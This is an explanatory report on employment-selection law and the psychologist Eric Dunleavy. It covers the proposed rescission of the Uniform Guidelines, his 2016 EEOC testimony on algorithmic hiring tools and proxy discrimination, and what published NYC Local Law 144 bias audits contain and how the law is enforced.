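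SIOP "strongly" opposed rescinding the Guidelines and said any government that did so should replace them with a modernised version. It argued that without them, managers could define merit however they liked, and employers would have to follow a patchwork of court rulings and state rules. SIOP had also wanted a modern version in 2011, when it stressed that the Guidelines conflicted with newer research. In 2025 it instead stressed that their application reflected five decades of accumulated knowledge.

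The brief's economic argument is weaker. SIOP claimed that well-designed, validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20 to 50 percent, and cited a 2022 paper by Paul Sackett and colleagues. In that paper, they studied how well selection procedures predict job performance and concluded that earlier research had substantially overestimated this for many procedures.

The Office of Legal Counsel found in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact had pressured employers to discriminate by race, according to the Justice Department. Mondaq reported that the office also concluded that the validation requirements "radically deviate" from Title VII's business necessity defence and that common selection procedures should be presumptively lawful.

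This presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the unlawful requirements were a high school education and two aptitude tests. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

The EEOC has been moving in the same direction. The law firm Amundsen Davis describes a shift in 2026 from disparate impact towards claims of intentional discrimination, including claims by members of majority groups. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). According to Littler, the commission filed about 97 lawsuits over substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September, about as many as the year before,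 though the number has generally been declining.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines through two initiatives, one for the interpretive parts and one for recordkeeping, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A proposed rescission had reached the White House by October, but the Guidelines remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a final rule removes them. OPM's change to the federal government's own hiring rules took effect on July 31, but agencies must still use job-related procedures, and the practical effect on private employers is limited, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

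Gutman and Dunleavy's 2011 warning about federal agencies is therefore out of date, at least for disparate impact. Employers still face private lawsuits because Title VII allows disparate impact claims, and some state laws may still require them to collect data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. But private plaintiffs must satisfy Rule 23 to sue as a class in federal court, and *Dukes* made that harder.

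## From the 2016 testimony on big data to bias audits of AI hiring tools

Dunleavy had spent about a decade checking tests, interviews and application forms for adverse impact when employers began to use software for some of their screening. In 2016 he, Whitney Botsford Morgan and Peter DeVries published the chapter "Using Big Data to Create Diversity and Inclusion in Organizations" in *Big Data at Work*, a book for I-O psychologists. When Dunleavy cited the chapter that October, he listed it with two papers on how algorithms can discriminate and said that little research was available.

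### The EEOC testimony

Dunleavy testified at the EEOC's public meeting on big data in the workplace on October 13, 2016. He spoke on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), the professional body for human resources staff, and told the commissioners that he had "no vested interest" in whether employers used big data tools.

*Written Testimony of Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD* (2016) described these tools as using machine learning to combine large, constantly changing datasets from several sources. The machine learning finds rules in existing data and uses them to predict an outcome. A tool might score résumés, mine social media, record how an applicant plays a video game, or analyse what applicants say in a video interview, how they say it and what they look like while saying it.

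Dunleavy thought employers were asking familiar questions. Psychologists had for decades used "biodata", facts about a person's life and work history, to predict performance, absence and turnover. It was also unclear how many employers had adopted the new methods. In a SHRM survey of 279 members, 32 percent said their organisation used big data in human resources. Members whose organisations did not use it most often cited a lack of expertise.

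Dunleavy thought that algorithmic tools used for high-stakes decisions "would seem to be no different than traditional selection procedures", though some people doubted whether an algorithm was a selection procedure at all. If it is one, the three-step test from *Griggs* and later law applies in the usual way. Otherwise, an employer could replace a written test with résumé-scoring software and argue that it no longer had to validate anything.

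He also pointed out that people make important choices before an algorithm scores anyone. They choose the input data, the work outcome to predict and the prediction method. They also decide whether to check for adverse impact, and for which groups.

A hiring model can discriminate because of the outcome it is trained to predict. If supervisors have given women lower ratings for equally good work, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will also score women lower. In *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel, PhD*, Trindel (2016), the EEOC's chief analyst, called such an algorithm "a high-tech way of replicating past behavior". She imagined a Silicon Valley company, staffed mainly by young, single white and Asian American men, that wanted software to find people who fitted its culture. The software might favour applicants who would work all night and who preferred a Friday happy hour over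 help with childcare. It would tend to screen out women, older workers and people of other races.

### Leaving race and sex out of the algorithm

Dunleavy's most debatable argument was that intentional discrimination by an algorithm "may not be an issue of concern" if the algorithm does not include group membership and its designers did not directly consider it.

The obvious difficulty is proxies, factors that stand in for race or sex because they correlate with them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *EEOC Big Data Comments* (2016), sent to the agency after the hearing, described how some screening systems for entry-level service jobs preferred applicants who lived nearby, because they tended to stay longer. This preference could hurt people in disadvantaged areas, who are disproportionately people of colour.

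Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for a job, and 300 of the white applicants and 150 of the Black applicants live within half an hour of it. If the software has no data on race and advances only those people, the selection rates are still 60 percent for white applicants and 30 percent for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50.

Dunleavy's written testimony does not discuss proxies, although it cites *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst about this kind of discrimination. He closed with unanswered questions, and his DCI colleagues Holland and Haimann gave proxies as an example of these in *EEOC Hearing on Big Data*.

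The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Big data and employment* (2016) drew on Barocas and Selbst to argue that algorithms can discriminate systematically, often unintentionally and invisibly, even when no company would openly use race or sex as a criterion. An employer that buys software from a vendor may not know which criteria the model uses.

Despite this objection, Dunleavy's argument is mostly sound as a claim about intent. An employer that prefers short commutes because they predict lower turnover, without considering race, has not intentionally discriminated. In its comments on the hearing, the ACLU (2016) made much the same distinction between an advertiser that ticks a box to show a job only to men, which is intentional discrimination, and an advertising platform whose algorithm learns that men click more often, which produces a disproportionate impact.

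The weak point is the word "directly". An employer could choose commuting time because it knows this will keep Black applicants out. That would be intentional discrimination, even though the algorithm would not include race and its designers could say they had considered only distance. Leaving out race and sex is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, because it is easy to do and does not explain why the other factors are there.

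Dunleavy's own answer to unintended effects was the usual adverse impact analysis. He told the EEOC that the three-step test suited these tools. The first step, determining whether a tool has a substantial adverse impact, does not require understanding the model. An analyst can calculate the ratio of 0.50 in the commuting example from each applicant's race and whether the software advanced them. The employer must therefore collect data on race, even if it keeps those data from the algorithm.

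An analysis of applicants leaves out people who never had the chance to apply. The ACLU was worried about targeted job advertisements and cited Carnegie Mellon research showing that men were disproportionately shown advertisements for high-paying executive jobs. If an employer's advertisement reaches 9,000 men and 1,000 women, a tenth of each group applies and the employer hires a tenth of each group's applicants, it hires 90 men and 10 women, but the impact ratio is 1.00. The ACLU suggested that the EEOC might need to broaden its definition of an applicant. The 2010 committee that Dunleavy helped organise had counted only people who expressed interest in a position.

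His answer also depends on disparate impact law, which federal agencies have since largely stopped enforcing.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Dunleavy said he had seen little research on the validity or adverse impact of these tools, and he named two obstacles to such research. It may be hard to identify what a complex model measures, and a model that keeps learning may not be the same procedure from one month to the next. According to Holland and Haimann, DCI's clients were asking how to defend an algorithm that changes and whether a "black box" could ever be defensible.

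Kathleen Lundquist, an I-O psychologist who ran the consulting firm APTMetrics, went into more detail at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Kathleen K. Lundquist, PhD* (2016), she described an algorithm that could score more than 100,000 data points. The average candidate had results for only about 500 of them, and probably not the same 500 as the next candidate, so two people competing for a job were in effect taking different tests.

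Lundquist considered it circular for a vendor to argue that its algorithm is valid by design because it selects whatever correlates with good performance. If a model tests 1,000 irrelevant facts about current employees, about 50 will correlate with performance at the 5 percent significance level by chance. Large datasets also make tiny correlations statistically significant, as Dunleavy and Gutman had pointed out in 2011. Lundquist wanted employers to study what the job requires, try the model on new data and validate every version they use for decisions.

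The Center for Democracy & Technology was more pessimistic, writing that there were no generally accepted, methodically tested theories of how to identify a good employee. That claim overlooks decades of I-O psychology research, including the biodata studies that Dunleavy cited. But that research concerned particular tests and questionnaires and does not show that a new model built from social media posts works.

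Dunleavy was less prescriptive than Lundquist. He said it "may be prudent" for employers to consider what a tool measures, what research supports it and whether groups score differently. He had seen some employers adopt a tool after doing this and others decide against one. He gave no numbers, so his experience is little help in judging how often the tools were good.

### Panels, committees and talks with agencies

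After OFCCP cited his book on adverse impact, Dunleavy told Ruland that analysts could evaluate new technologies for adverse impact "just like traditional selection tools". He is right about adverse impact, because selection rates are calculated the same way whatever tool is used. A model that changes complicates the analysis, since a year's data may pool decisions by several versions. His remark did not cover validation, which is harder still.

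In 2022 Dunleavy served on a committee on AI in employment decisions at the Institute for Workplace Equality, the employer association where he is on the faculty. Victoria Lipnic, one of the EEOC commissioners at the 2016 hearing, chaired the committee, which the institute says had 40 experts. The members included data scientists, I-O psychologists, former officials, companies that sell or use AI tools, and lawyers for both employers and workers, according to a summary on JD Supra.

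The committee recommended that employers tell applicants when they use AI to assess them and obtain their consent, SHRM reported. It also wanted vendors to be open with employers about their tools, and employers to know the source and quality of the data. Zachary Chertok, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, generally agreed with the report but complained that it took the use of AI for granted and advised employers on how to avoid the worst case. His criticism fairly describes the report, which came from an employer association, though the advice on notice and consent went further than federal law required. Dunleavy was one of the 40 committee members behind the recommendations.

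DCI Consulting Group says Dunleavy was also on a SIOP task force that discussed AI-based assessments with the EEOC and OFCCP. This appears to be the task force that SIOP launched in the fall of 2021 under the psychologist Chris Nye. According to SIOP, whose account quotes only Nye, the task force's members met EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling at SIOP's 2022 conference and again later that year, and the second meeting led to plans for a public webinar.

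Dunleavy joined Lipnic and three other speakers at a 2023 conference workshop on the AI committee's findings, according to Jackson Lewis' *NILG 2023 National Conference*. In July 2024 he was on a panel called "The Uniform Guidelines on Trial: Can They Meet the Challenge of Evaluating Artificial Intelligence?" According to DCI Consulting's *Speaking Engagements*, the panel planned to cover where the Guidelines were useful, where they fell short and how state and local laws differed. Dunleavy's own position is not clear from this description of the panel. His colleagues wrote the DCI Consulting Blog's posts about AI hiring laws between August 2024 and April 2026.

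### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made one part of Dunleavy's approach compulsory. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a recent bias audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper, explain the requirements, which work roughly like this:

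1. The employer decides whether its software is covered. The law applies to tools that score, rank or screen candidates and substantially assist or replace human judgment.
2. An independent auditor obtains data on how the tool has treated real candidates. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their data. If there are too few real data, the auditor can use test data instead.
3. The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the share of the group that it advances. For a tool that gives scores, it is the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone.
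4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio.
5. The employer publishes a summary on its website and notifies candidates that it uses the tool. It needs a new audit within a year to keep using it.

If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool.

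The median is a convenient cutoff, but few employers with many applicants interview half of them. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio of the women's rate to the men's will be 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

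The biggest omission from a bias audit is validation, which checks whether the hiring procedure is job-related. Software that scored applicants at random would do very well in an audit with enough applicants, because no group would score much higher than another, but it would be useless for choosing employees. A good test of a skill the job requires could do much worse. The law also does not require the audit to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

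### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits, because the city had no central collection. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Employers have considerable freedom to decide that their software is not covered, so the other companies were not necessarily breaking the law.

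In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.80. Both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had an independent 4 percent chance of being low, 56 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may also come from small groups, where the significance tests Dunleavy recommends would help.

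Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few lacked this information for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

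$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants and the highest rate for any group is also 50 percent, so the group's reported ratio is 1.00. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to this group, its ratio could be as low as 0.67 if the tool selected none of them, or as high as 1.33 if it selected them all.

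On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. The 2010 committee had struggled with the same problem.

Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data rather than data from real hiring, and in at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator.

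### DCI as an auditor

DCI and Holistic AI each produced 20 percent of the reports, more than any other auditor. Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. All were in DCI's audits, and all but one concerned tools from the hiring software company HireVue. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses.

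Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause in every case, but one plausible cause is that the law allows data to be pooled. Even so, a JetBlue applicant cannot tell from the company's audit how much of it is about JetBlue. DCI's biography of Dunleavy does not list the bias audits he has worked on.

Dunleavy told the EEOC that he had no vested interest, which was plausible because DCI Consulting could earn money from checking traditional tests as easily as algorithms. That claim would be harder to make now, since DCI can sell more audits as employers use more of these tools. *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, published by DCI, offers the firm's services as an independent auditor and warns potential clients about lawsuits, fines and bad press. Calculating an impact ratio leaves little room for bias, but someone still has to choose which employers' data to pool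 and which period to cover.

### Enforcement

Few employers have had much reason to worry about the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt, 2026), a post by two of Dunleavy's colleagues. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

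DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter item republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Employers that ignored the law were therefore harder to catch than those that published a poor audit. The city has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.
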